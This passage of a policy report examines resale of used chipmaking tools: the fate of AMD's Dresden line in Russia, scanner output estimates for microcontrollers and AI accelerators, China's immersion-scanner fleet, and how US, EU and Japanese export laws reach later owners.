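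Equipping a fab by buying used tools one at a time is slow, and in a shortage it may be impossible. In 2022, the industry news site 3D InCites reported Greig's estimate that fewer than 100 used 200 mm tools were on the market, in questionable condition. A commercial fab typically needs several hundred tools of the right types and in the right proportions, so nobody could have equipped one from open listings at the time.

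The buyer of a complete line gets tools that have already worked together. The scanners match one another, the measuring tools are set up for the films the deposition tools make, and there are roughly enough etchers to keep up with the scanners. The seller may add spare parts, maintenance records and, if it is closing the plant, introductions to engineers it is about to lay off. It may also license the process, which is the full sequence of steps with the recipe for each.

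A process license can cost nearly as much as the machines. In its annual report for 2008, AMD, the American processor company, said it had sold 200 mm equipment and licensed the related process technology to one unnamed buyer, which press reports identified as the Russian chipmaker Angstrem. AMD recorded about $191 million in revenue for the technology. For the machines, it recorded a gain of about $167 million and held another $49 million in payments for those it had not yet delivered. The full price was at least the sum of these amounts, $407 million, because a gain leaves out the value at which the seller carried the machines in its accounts. The process technology therefore accounted for at most 47% of the price.

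The buyer of a production line must still provide a great deal, even when the sale includes the process. According to 3D InCites, a 200 mm fab with new tools cost about $2 to $3 billion in 2022, including roughly $1 billion for the building. Buying used machines doesn't reduce the cost of the building. Namdar and Saénz add that a fab may use as many as 300 different inputs, including wafers, gases and chemicals, some of them at extreme purity. It needs a set of masks for each chip design, and engineers who can run and repair every type of tool. It also needs customers, who can't design a chip for the fab until they have its process design kit, a package of rules and electrical models that describes what the line can make.

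### Qimonda's memory tools in Texas

Qimonda, a German memory chip maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009, and its American subsidiaries sought bankruptcy protection the next month. Evertiq's *TI gets 'go-ahead' on Qimonda assets* reports that a US bankruptcy court in Delaware approved the sale of the machinery at Qimonda's plant in Sandston, Virginia, near Richmond, to Texas Instruments (TI) for $172.5 million. The ruling covered only the machinery, which TI planned to use to equip a new factory.

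That factory was in Richardson, Texas, where TI had finished the shell of a building a few years earlier and left it empty. It became the first fab to make analog chips on 300 mm wafers and was in production within about two years of the purchase. The price was very low. According to figures in 3D InCites, new tools for a 200 mm fab would have cost $1 to $2 billion in 2022, and 300 mm tools generally cost more. The comparison spans 13 years and two wafer sizes, but it leaves little doubt that TI got a bargain by buying from a bankruptcy during a recession.

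Qimonda's recipes were for memory chips and would have been of little use to TI, which had its own analog processes, engineers and waiting customers. TI lacked a large set of 300 mm tools that already worked together. Its purchase also counts against the claim of one of Namdar and Saénz's interviewees that companies such as TI typically don't buy used equipment for production, though the interviewee may have had single tools or more recent years in mind. A large chipmaker that ignores the everyday used market may still buy a whole fab's worth of tools when they are offered cheaply.

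The South Korean memory company SK hynix preserved even more continuity when it moved 200 mm tools from Cheongju to Wuxi, in eastern China, around 2020. Its contract-manufacturing subsidiary set up the new plant with a local state-owned partner and took the majority stake. SK hynix already ran a large memory fab in Wuxi, and the people responsible for running the tools still came from the same company. In-house moves like this can also take capacity across a border.

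### AMD's Dresden line in Russia

The AMD sale went very differently. In 2008 AMD was converting Fab 30, its factory in Dresden, Germany, from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers. Angstrem, a Soviet-era chipmaker in Zelenograd, near Moscow, wanted the old tools for a new plant under a company called Angstrem-T. An AMD executive said the US State Department and the European Union had both agreed to the transfer, according to *AMD sells Fab 30 200mm equipment to Russia* (De Maesschalck, 2008). Angstrem expected to start making 130 nm chips in autumn 2009 and hoped to get a permit for 90 nm technology a couple of years later.

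Press accounts at the time overstated the price. Angstrem's chief executive had said that most of an €815 million loan, then worth about $1.2 billion, would pay for AMD's equipment and technology. From this, Tom's Hardware's *AMD On Track To Report A Profit For Q3* (2008) calculated a price of at least $600 million and predicted that AMD would record more than $400 million of it in the third quarter. AMD recorded $191 million. The second-quarter payment, which the press put at €132 million or about $190 million, suggests a total of around $430 to $450 million. If so, the tools and process accounted for a little over a third of the loan.

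The new owner may not have received everything AMD was selling, either. AMD's accounts show about another $26 million in gains from selling 200 mm equipment to other buyers that year. AMD doesn't list the machines, but when a newspaper describes a line as sold to one customer, some of its tools can still have gone to others.

The schedule was unrealistic from the start. AMD had delivered most of the tools by the middle of 2008, but according to Silicon Semiconductor's *New Russian plant built by German company*, the building would not be ready for equipment until the end of 2009. On these dates, Angstrem was planning to make chips a few months before it could install the machines, and even without delays the tools would have spent about a year and a half in storage. The contractor, M+W Zander, was refitting a fab from 1991 at an estimated cost of €150 million, with about 6,000 square meters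 of cleanroom, a utility building and an energy supply center.

The machines seem to have spent about six years in a warehouse in the Netherlands. An old copy of an online encyclopedia article, *Angstrem (company)*, reports that Angstrem-T stored the tools for its 90 and 130 nm lines there temporarily and finished importing them in July 2014. The article is weak evidence for the exact date, but the date fits what followed. The plant made its first chips in 2016, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian High Tech Project Struggles after U.S. Sanctions* (2018), about eight years after AMD delivered most of the machines. Angstrem-T therefore had nothing to sell until its nine-year loan term was nearly over.

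Leonid Reiman, the former Russian communications minister who owned Angstrem-T, partly blamed the United States. The US government restricted exports of technology with military uses after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. In 2016, a month after the plant opened, the Treasury imposed sanctions that barred the company from dealing with American firms, on which it relied heavily. Reiman said the factory was running but procurement was still a problem.

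Sanctions probably did a lot of harm at that stage, but they can't explain the earlier delay. By the time of the annexation, the project was already more than four years behind schedule, even though both governments had consented to it. The late building and the stored machines are enough to explain much of that delay, and they also made the later damage worse. If production had begun in 2010, the plant would have had several years to qualify its tools, build up stocks of parts and find customers before American suppliers withdrew.

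Angstrem-T's output never came close to its planned capacity, which the encyclopedia article gives as 15,000 wafers a month. Its 2017 revenue was 101 million rubles, about $1.5 million, against debts of 87.4 billion rubles. At the planned rate, that revenue would have been less than $9 a wafer, well below the price of a blank one. Sources disagree about which technology the company had mastered. The Moscow Times describes its products as 90 and 130 nm chips, but Russian press coverage of its later bankruptcy said it had got no further than 250 nm. An industry source told The Moscow Times that the market for such chips had shrunk while the company waited.

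VEB, the state development bank that had made the loan, took over the plant. A draft government plan called for Angstrem-T to move on to 28 nm chips, but fabs make logic chips at that node on 300 mm wafers, so the plan would have required an almost completely new set of tools. The failed purchase also endangered a fab that was already working, because Angstrem, the older company, had guaranteed the loan. In a dispute over the guarantee, an appeal court held Angstrem responsible for €1.2 billion, according to www1.ru's *1.2 Billion Euros Recovered from Russian Strategic Microchip Plant* (2026). The debt left Angstrem with a 2024 loss of 47 times its annual revenue, as The Moscow Times' *Russia's Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026) reports. Angstrem is still an important supplier to Russia's defense industry, and a court has approved a rescue plan that involves closing its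 unprofitable production lines.

### The Dresden line's third owner

VEB moved Angstrem-T's equipment to NM-Tech in a 2021 sale within Russia, giving the tools their third owner. They now appear to be part of a working fab. Frontier India's *Russia’s Mysterious Chipmaker Is Quietly Building a New Semiconductor Operation* (2026), which draws on the Russian outlet CNews, reports that the neighboring chipmaker Mikron ran short of capacity for its 180 nm products in 2025 and turned to NM-Tech. After tests, NM-Tech's plant produced its first dies for Mikron.

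Mikron was a good first customer for NM-Tech's plant, which had a troubled history. Industry experts told CNews that Mikron and NM-Tech use similar types of equipment. Mikron already knew how to make the chips and had buyers for them, so NM-Tech could judge its own tools against a proven product. Angstrem-T, by contrast, had tried to start up the tools, the process and the business at once.

By 2025, NM-Tech had also put about 118 billion rubles of borrowed money into its 130, 180 and 250 nm processes. That is around $1.6 billion at the 2026 exchange rate, more than three times what AMD probably received for the tools and the process together. Most of the funding came from a VEB credit line for equipment, intellectual property and starting production. The sum may include new machines, and NM-Tech has probably replaced some of the originals, so it isn't simply the cost of reviving the Dresden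 line. But it gives some idea of how small a part of the expense the used tools can be.

NM-Tech's own technical material describes a plant with modest capabilities. In July 2026 Evstigneev (2026) presented the company's design kits in *Развитие инфраструктуры проектирования для отечественных технологий* ("Developing design infrastructure for domestic technologies"). NM-Tech offers kits for 250 and 130 nm, and the 250 nm kit has a wider choice of memory blocks and operating voltages. A 90 nm kit is still in development, according to Frontier India. Eighteen years after AMD sold the tools, the fab that inherited them is offering customers the process that Angstrem had hoped to run in 2009. A design kit proves only that the company is inviting orders, and NM-Tech publishes little about how many wafers it makes.

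NM-Tech is also still filling gaps. In July 2026 it advertised for an engineer to set up chip packaging, since it depends on other firms to turn its wafers into finished parts. The secondhand market can much more easily supply a fab that is adding one missing capability at a time than one being built from nothing. C4ADS (2025), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, traced a single used plasma etcher that reached Russia despite sanctions and export controls. One etcher can raise the output of a whole line in a working fab that is short of etching capacity, though it would be useless in an empty building.

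### What separated working fabs from stored tools

| Transfer | Money | Time to production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qimonda to TI, 2009 | $172.5 million for the tools | within about two years | working 300 mm analog fab |
| AMD to Angstrem-T, 2008 | at least $407 million for tools and process | about eight years | $1.5 million in revenue in 2017, then bankruptcy |
| Angstrem-T to NM-Tech, 2021 | about 118 billion rubles in loans for the wider program | about four years to the first dies for Mikron | 180 nm production, volume unknown |

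TI paid less than half as much for its machines as Angstrem-T did and got its fab running several times faster, so price doesn't explain the outcomes. Process licenses don't explain them either, since Angstrem-T bought one from AMD and another from IBM, while TI had no use for Qimonda's.

The clearest difference in the first years was that TI already had an empty building, whereas Angstrem's tools arrived long before anyone could install them. The next clearest was experience. TI and SK hynix had run modern fabs for decades, and NM-Tech got its first reported order from a company that was already making the product on similar machines. Angstrem had made chips since Soviet times, but it was trying to adopt a foreign process on foreign tools in a new plant, and the loan was falling due whether or not the chips worked.

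These are only a few cases, and the causes overlap. The company with the least relevant experience was also the one sanctioned, so the comparison can't show how Angstrem-T would have done with full access to American suppliers, or how quickly TI would have managed without it. The order of events suggests that export restrictions affect a fab most while it is still being set up. They hit Angstrem-T when it had untested tools and hardly any income. By 2025 Russia was under far stricter controls, yet NM-Tech started production, with funding from a state bank and an experienced neighbor.

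Outsiders who added a 130 nm fab to their count of Russian capacity when AMD delivered the machines would have been wrong for at least eight years. If they then removed it after the bankruptcy, they would have missed the production that began under a different name, with no new export from Germany to draw attention to it.

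## What a factory with secondhand tools can produce

A fab finishes wafers only as fast as its slowest group of tools allows. Scanners are often that group, because they are among the most expensive machines on the line and owners buy no more of them than they need. Their capacity gives a quick ceiling on a fab's output:

wafers per month = scanner throughput × hours × availability ÷ exposures per wafer

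Throughput is the number of wafers a scanner can expose in an hour. Availability is the share of the month it spends exposing wafers that will become products. Each wafer goes back to a scanner for every patterned layer, so the formula divides by the number of exposures per wafer.

### One used 200 mm scanner

Suppose a used scanner exposes 100 wafers an hour and runs for 75% of a 720-hour month, for a total of 54,000 exposures. If making the chip requires exposing each wafer 24 times, the scanner can support 2,250 finished wafers a month.

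A simple microcontroller might cover 4 mm². A 200 mm wafer has room for about 7,850 of them by area, but square chips don't fit neatly around the edge of a circle. A standard approximation of the edge loss, π × diameter ÷ √(2 × chip area), subtracts about 220 chips and leaves roughly 7,630. If 90% of them work, the scanner supports about 185 million microcontrollers a year. Allowing for saw lanes 0.08 mm wide between chips would lower the total to about 170 million.

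The assumed speed is realistic for machines on the market. Moov's *ASML PAS 5500/700* advertises a used KrF scanner that prints features down to 150 nm and handles more than 120 wafers an hour, which would raise monthly output to 2,700 wafers. Moov also offers an i-line stepper rated at more than 93 wafers an hour, enough for about 2,090 a month. Both ratings apply to machines in good working order, but the KrF listing gives the scanner's operational status as "unknown".

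The other inputs are assumptions. ASML quotes uptime above 97% for one of its immersion scanners, but uptime usually includes hours when a machine could run but has no wafers to expose. The 75% in the example allows for waiting, test wafers and repairs, and a fab running old machines without the toolmaker's help could do worse. The 24 exposures and the 90% yield are round numbers for an uncomplicated mature process. With 30 exposures, output would fall to 1,800 wafers.

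Most fabs use more than one class of scanner, and the class that can process the fewest wafers limits the fab's output. Suppose a fab owns both of Moov's machines, and its chip needs the KrF scanner for 10 layers and the i-line stepper for 14. At 75% availability, the KrF scanner could handle 6,480 wafers a month but the stepper only about 3,590, so the KrF scanner would be idle almost half the time. A second i-line stepper would raise the fab's maximum output by 80%.

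Such machines are common. ASML's *Three decades of PAS 5500* reports that the company has refurbished and resold well over 500 PAS 5500 systems. Seven scanners like the one in the first example would have been enough for the 15,000 wafers a month that Angstrem-T planned.

### University and garage fabs

Laboratories that make very few chips also use secondhand tools. ASML adapts refurbished PAS 5500 machines to 3, 4 and 6-inch wafers, which suit research and some specialized products. These products include the lasers used to send data between machines in AI data centers, so old lithography tools already play a small part in AI hardware.

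An inspector who used the formula to estimate a university laboratory's output from its stepper's rating would overstate that output many times over. A batch of 25 wafers with 24 exposures each needs 600 passes, which the i-line stepper could finish in about six and a half hours. A laboratory that runs one batch a month would use little more than 1% of the stepper's capacity. The limit on output is how quickly a few students and technicians can take the wafers through the other steps.

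Even so, that batch of 200 mm wafers would hold about 190,000 of the 4 mm² microcontrollers. A very small fab could meet a specialized need for simple chips if it had a stable process, which few research laboratories have.

Hobbyists have made chips on an even smaller scale. Sam Zeloof, an American student, made an amplifier chip with six transistors in his parents' garage in 2018, using surplus and home-built equipment. A chip he made in 2021 had 100 transistors with gates about 10 micrometers long, more than 60 times the width of the finest lines Moov's KrF scanner prints. A large AI accelerator has tens of billions of transistors, so fabs on this scale do not affect the supply of AI computing.

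### An AI accelerator on an immersion scanner

The same formula applies to a large AI chip, but the wafers are bigger, there are more exposures, and far more of the chips fail. The example here is a single 800 mm² die, close to the largest chip a scanner can print in one field. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives the field as 26 by 33 mm, or 858 mm².

The NXT:1980Di is the immersion scanner that matters most in this trade. ASML (2015) rated it at 275 wafers an hour when new. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, give 275 to 330 for the class that includes its faster successor, the NXT:1980Fi. They calculate a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year for a scanner that never stops. At 75% availability, the NXT:1980Di makes about 1.8 million.

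The number of exposures is less certain. Tom's Hardware counts up to 34 patterning steps without EUV, while Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps and that the fab has to expose about a dozen of the finest layers two or four times. The two figures probably measure different things. The 34 may cover only the layers that need an immersion scanner, if the fab prints the coarser ones on dry machines. A fab that used immersion scanners for every layer would need at least 80 passes, and perhaps 92 to 116 if the 80 doesn't include the repeated exposures.

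Estimates of yield also differ. Hindustan Times reports that industry insiders put yield at about 40% for advanced chips made with older lithography, compared with the usual 80%. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that yield is roughly 20% for the largest dies from Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, makes those dies on its 7 nm process.

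A 300 mm wafer holds about 64 dies of 800 mm². With the older scanner's 275 wafers an hour and 75% availability, the results are:

| Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per month | Good dies per year at 20% yield | Good dies per year at 40% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 4,370 | 670,000 | 1.34 million |
| 80 | 1,860 | 285,000 | 570,000 |

The 20% column is the better guide for a die this large. Even the lowest result is large for one machine, given that Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend accelerators in 2025. Many of those contained dies that TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect.

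### Why large chips yield so badly

The two yield estimates may describe the same process. Epoch AI explains that yield falls exponentially as chips get larger, because one defect in the wrong place can ruin a chip of any size, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. In the simplest model, yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²).

If 20% of 800 mm² dies work, the model implies 0.2 defects per square centimeter. The same process would then yield about 45% on 400 mm² dies, close to the insiders' figure, and 99% on 4 mm² microcontrollers. Real defects tend to cluster, so the model is only approximate, but it still explains why a process that fails on most accelerator dies can work well for small chips.

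Chip designers can adapt to a poor process by using smaller dies. Huawei's Ascend 910C used two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the newer Ascend 950 uses two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks the likely reason is yield, since Huawei now depends much more on SMIC. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a wafer gives about 13 good dies of 800 mm² or about 64 good dies of 400 mm², enough for 32 pairs. Splitting an 800 mm² chip in two therefore gets about two and a half times as much working silicon from the same scanner, though the fab then has to join the halves in one package.

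Smaller features raise costs and reduce yields further. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%. David Dai of the brokerage Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Low yields have made advanced production expensive but have not stopped it so far, because SMIC and Huawei have been willing to pay.

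### What else limits output

The results in the table are upper bounds because they assume that the scanner spends every working hour on one product and that etchers, deposition tools and inspection machines keep up with the extra work of multiple patterning.

Production can fall far below what the scanners would allow, as SMIC's capacity shows. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the 90 or so immersion scanners that Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm-class wafers. The formula gives a similar range, 2.0 to 4.7 million a year. But SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures it called conservative. China has hundreds of immersion scanners, and 14 to 33 would be enough for 60,000 wafers a month.

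Most of the other scanners are probably used to make different chips. China produces about two thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times. Memory production uses many more machines. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that CXMT, the country's largest maker of DRAM (the working memory in computers), runs three fabs that can each process around 100,000 wafers a month. CXMT uses quadruple patterning for its newest products, which takes more scanner time.

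An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of DRAM chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. The version of the Ascend 950 planned for late 2026 carries 144 gigabytes of it. The United States bars the three main producers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, from selling HBM to China, and no Chinese company can yet make it in volume. CXMT is reportedly doing early production runs of a recent generation. Huawei designs its own HBM and doesn't disclose who makes it.

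Extra logic dies are of little use without this memory, so adding a used scanner to SMIC's lines might not lead to any more finished accelerators. Liang and Li (2026), however, argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7 nm-class production is holding China back more immediately than its ability to design chips. Both shortages can exist at once, because a company with enough memory may still be waiting for production capacity at SMIC. Outsiders can't tell which shortage limits Huawei's output in a given month without knowing how much HBM it has. Packaging is a third constraint, since the dies and the memory have to be joined precisely in one module.

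### How many immersion scanners China has

The most detailed count comes from the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank. The count is by Nicholas Brown, a former US export control official, and Saif Khan, who advised the White House and the Commerce Department on technology policy. They estimate that Chinese-owned fabs imported 343 ASML immersion scanners between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026).

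About 270 of the 343 scanners are what CTS calls the NXT:1980i. ASML has never sold a scanner under that exact name, and Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* suggests that it covers both the Di and the Fi versions. Another 28 are more advanced models, and about 45 are older ones. Most of the NXT:1980i machines were bought in two years, around 90 in 2024 and 89 in 2025. The machines bought in those two years cost more than $13 billion, or about $73 million each.

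The total counts imports, and CTS did not subtract machines that their owners had retired or re-exported, so it overstates the number of scanners now working. CTS also left out foreign-owned fabs in China, such as SK hynix's memory plant in Wuxi, so the total understates the number of all scanners in China.

ASML doesn't publish its sales by model and country, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, nobody can reconstruct CTS's yearly figures from ASML's accounts. Neither newspaper report explains how CTS got them. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so if CTS's figures are right, China took 70% of them in the first year and 68% in the second. That is a remarkable share, especially after the Netherlands began requiring licenses for the NXT:1980i in September 2024.

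The 2024 figure is fairly well supported. Fedasiuk and Torres also give China 70% of ASML's immersion sales that year and value the machines at $5 to $7 billion, which fits within ASML's total Chinese sales of nearly $12 billion. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained sales data from the toolmakers, likewise found that Chinese companies were buying immersion scanners aggressively. The 2025 figure is harder to check. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41% to 33% that year, yet CTS gives almost the same number of NXT:1980i machines as in 2024.

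Other published totals are close to 343 but add little support. Hindustan Times gives "at least 340" machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. The newspaper is probably using the same estimate, since subtracting CTS's purchases for 2024 and 2025 from 343 leaves at most 164, which is also less than half the total. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, refers to an estimated 350 in operation but gives no source.

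CTS also estimates that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year in a Chinese fab with enough supporting equipment. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so with 80 exposures and a 20% yield, the formula gives enough dies for roughly 180,000 of these two-die accelerators. CTS's figure is plausible for a single scanner, but multiplying it by 343 would overstate the fleet's output, because the older models are less suitable and most of the fleet is used to make other chips.

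### How many of them were bought used

Most of this capacity appears to have come from ASML as new machines. ASML sold 65 used lithography systems of all types worldwide in 2024 and 2025 combined. Even if all 65 had been NXT:1980i machines shipped to China, they would have made up little more than a third of the 179 that CTS counts for those years. The true share must be much smaller, because ASML also refurbishes the PAS 5500 and its early dry scanners, and sells used systems around the world.

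Sales through dealers are harder to rule out. Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* lists at least two used machines, including one built in 2022, and Tom's Hardware describes the model as readily available secondhand. A few listings don't establish that enough machines exist to equip a fab, or that the sellers could ship them to China. But ASML's figures leave out such sales, and none of the published counts separates used machines from new ones. Chinese fabs could have bought no used machines or a few dozen, but these are unlikely to make up most of the fleet.

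The secondhand trade could matter more for where these scanners go next. CTS warns that a machine sold to a mature-node fab may later help to make advanced chips. The owner can upgrade the line, move the scanner or its key parts to a restricted factory, or split the work between fabs by sending half-finished wafers from one to another. In the last case the scanner never moves, so even a perfect record of its location would not show that it was helping to make advanced chips.

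Upgrades have a similar effect. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, improving the accuracy, stability and speed of older machines could help Chinese manufacturers recover a meaningful amount of advanced capacity. The roughly 45 older scanners in CTS's count may therefore be more useful than one would expect from their model numbers.

### New Chinese tools as an alternative

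A Chinese fab that can't get a foreign machine, new or used, may be able to buy a Chinese one. The substitute's quality depends on the type of tool.

Chinese companies have made the most progress in etching, deposition, cleaning and polishing. Their tools can cost 20 to 30% less than comparable foreign ones, according to an analyst quoted in Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks*. Deutsche Bank expects four companies, including the etcher maker AMEC, to win 25 to 30% of China's $28 billion market for wafer-processing equipment in 2026. Chinese suppliers' share could approach 40% if lithography and measurement tools are excluded.

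Three people told Reuters that Samsung and SK hynix had spent about two years evaluating AMEC's etchers for their Chinese factories. Both companies denied testing them for use in China. YMTC, China's main producer of flash memory, already uses AMEC equipment in its factories, which is better evidence of the etchers' quality.

Dry scanners are the next most advanced. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) makes i-line and KrF models, the same classes as the used machines on Moov. SMEE told the state-run newspaper Global Times that its scanners had supported the output of more than 10 million wafers on production lines, with an operating rate above 92%. That is about 15 years of work for one machine like the 200 mm scanner in the first example if SMEE counts every pass as a wafer, and far more if it counts only finished wafers. SMEE admits that its machines still trail foreign ones in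 speed and in overlay, which is how accurately a scanner places one layer on top of another.

Chinese immersion scanners are much further behind. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Reuters, July 2026) identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 that has absorbed teams from SMEE and another lithography firm. The company reportedly planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC and CXMT among the first customers. Even if those 25 machines were as good as ASML's, they would add about 7% to the fleet that CTS counts. Potkin's source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) compares the five machines planned for 2026 with ASML's annual output of about 130.

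Forecasters doubt that this will change soon. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to set a starting estimate of the mid-2030s for commercial-scale production of Chinese immersion scanners. It came out a month before the news about Aishengna, but a first handful of machines doesn't contradict it. JP Morgan analysts likewise noted that mass production requires good yield, overlay and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

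@lithos_graphein also sees a commercial obstacle. In this account, Nikon's immersion scanners are as good as ASML's, but Nikon can't get them into advanced fabs because chipmakers have built their processes around ASML's machines. A Chinese newcomer would face the same resistance as long as its customers could buy from ASML. By that reasoning, used ASML scanners also compete with Aishengna's, and a buyer might well choose a ten-year-old NXT:1980Di over an untested new machine.

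The secondhand trade matters least to Chinese fabs for etchers and cleaning tools, because they can buy new domestic machines that come with a warranty and repair service. Used immersion scanners and some advanced inspection tools are much harder to replace with domestic machines. Reuters also lists these inspection tools among the weaknesses of Chinese suppliers.

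## Which export laws reach the second and third owner

The United States claims legal authority over American chipmaking tools wherever they are, even when one foreign company resells them to another. Dutch, EU, Japanese and Korean export laws apply mainly when a tool leaves the territory. After that, those governments depend on any promises the first buyer made about use and resale.

### American machines

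The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover every item of US origin, wherever it is. Shipping such an item from one foreign country to another counts as a re-export, and changing its end user or end use within a foreign country counts as an in-country transfer. The EAR therefore apply when a German fab sells an American etcher to a Malaysian fab, and again when the Malaysian fab sells it to another fab in Malaysia.

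Most of these sales still need no license. Whether a sale needs one depends first on the tool's technical characteristics. BIS's Commerce Control List sorts chipmaking tools into numbered entries, four of which matter most here.

| Entry | What it covers | License for an ordinary mature-node fab in China? |
|---|---|---|
| 3B001 | the most capable tools, including EUV scanners, most immersion scanners and certain advanced etchers and deposition tools | yes |
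| 3B993 and 3B994 | specified tools that fall short of the 3B001 thresholds | usually not |
| 3B991 | most other chipmaking equipment, including typical 200 mm tools | no |

BIS added entries 3B993 and 3B994 to its chip-equipment controls in December 2024 and had made no further substantive changes when ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* came out in June 2026. Entry 3B991 is a catch-all for older and simpler machines. BIS controls these machines for antiterrorism reasons, so selling them to countries such as Iran and North Korea requires a license. Separate sanctions rules also require a license for sales to Russia.

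Whether a sale needs a license also depends on what the buyer makes. Under section 744.23 of the EAR, any item subject to the regulations needs a license if the seller knows it will help make chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. These are logic chips at 16/14 nm or below or with non-planar transistors, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and DRAM above a set density. Production equipment, including 3B991 tools, also needs a license if the seller knows that a Chinese plant makes chips but not whether any are advanced. A dealer with a 25-year-old etcher therefore has to find out what a Chinese buyer makes before shipping it without a license.

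The Entity List adds a third test, the buyer's identity. It names organizations that need a license to receive some or all items subject to the EAR, even if the items are ordinary. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* dates the listing of Huawei to 2019, SMIC to 2020 and the flash memory maker YMTC to 2022. The spring 2026 article does not name two other large Chinese chipmakers, CXMT and Hua Hong, among the listed companies. BIS lists legal entities individually, so for a long time a subsidiary with a different name could escape the restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended them to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but that November it suspended the extension for a year.

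An earlier owner's export violation can also restrict what later owners may do with a machine. General Prohibition Ten, in section 736.2 of the EAR, forbids anyone to buy, sell, store, move, finance, use or service an item subject to the regulations while knowing that it was exported unlawfully. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that the export was unlawful, so a dealer can't avoid the rule by not asking. The prohibition applies only if there was a violation. If a machine reached China lawfully in 2019, its export did not become a violation when BIS tightened its rules in 2022, but a new sale has to meet the rules in force on the day it takes place.

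### Foreign machines with American content

US law can also apply to a tool built in Japan or the Netherlands. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, which is 25% for most destinations, including China. Only parts that would need a license for the destination count toward that share, so it can easily be zero for an old stepper full of ordinary American electronics.

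The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made items if American technology or software played a specified role in making them and they are going to a specified place or company. Since December 2024, one version has covered the foreign-made equivalents of many 3B001 tools, including immersion scanners, when they are bound for China. Another covers a wider range of tools, including those classified under 3B991, when they are bound for companies marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, a group tied to advanced Chinese chipmaking. Both versions can apply to a tool because it contains a chip made with American equipment. Nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, so almost any modern tool can meet that condition.

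BIS then exempted shipments from about 30 countries, including key allies such as Japan and the Netherlands, from the US license requirement under these two versions. Its theory was that those governments have their own controls. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not exempt. As written, the exemption depends on where the shipment starts, so it can cover a Dutch scanner sent to China from the Netherlands but not the same scanner sent from South Korea.

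An earlier exemption applied to the immersion scanners most common in China. In 2023 BIS set the de minimis threshold at zero for machines such as the NXT:1980Di if they were destined for advanced-node production. A single controlled American part then made such a machine subject to US export rules, unless the country that first exported it had put it on its own control list. The Netherlands did that in September 2024, which moved the licensing of new exports from the US government to the Dutch government.

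### Dutch and EU law

The EU's Dual-Use Regulation (2021/821) requires a license to export listed items from the EU's customs territory. It applies to any exporter, so a second owner in Germany needs a license just as ASML does. Owners can sell most chipmaking tools from one member state to another without a license, but they must note on the invoice that exporting the tools from the EU requires one.

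The regulation lets member states add items to the common list for public security reasons. The Netherlands used this power in September 2023 for ASML's newer immersion scanners and a year later for the NXT:1970i and 1980i. The EU itself added several types of chipmaking equipment to the common list in November 2025.

EU law has no general equivalent of the American rule on re-export. When a Korean company resells a scanner it imported from the Netherlands, nothing leaves the EU, so there is no export to license. Brokers and technicians based in the EU sometimes need permission for deals between non-EU countries, but mainly when the goods might be used in weapons of mass destruction or for certain military purposes.

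As a substitute, a licensing office can require an end-use statement, in which the buyer declares what the machine is for and promises not to resell it abroad without consent. The promise binds the company that signed it, and if that company breaks it, the office may refuse its next license. The promise doesn't bind a third owner, who hasn't signed it. ASML didn't need a Dutch license to ship an NXT:1980Di to Korea in 2020, so the buyer didn't have to sign a statement for one.

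### Japanese and Korean law

Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the trade ministry, METI, licenses exports of listed goods. In July 2023 it added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the list. METI can attach conditions to a license, and exporters often have to get the buyer to pledge not to re-export without consent. A separate catch-all rule covers unlisted goods that might be put to military use. The act also covers some deals that people in Japan arrange between two other countries, but mainly when weapons are the concern.

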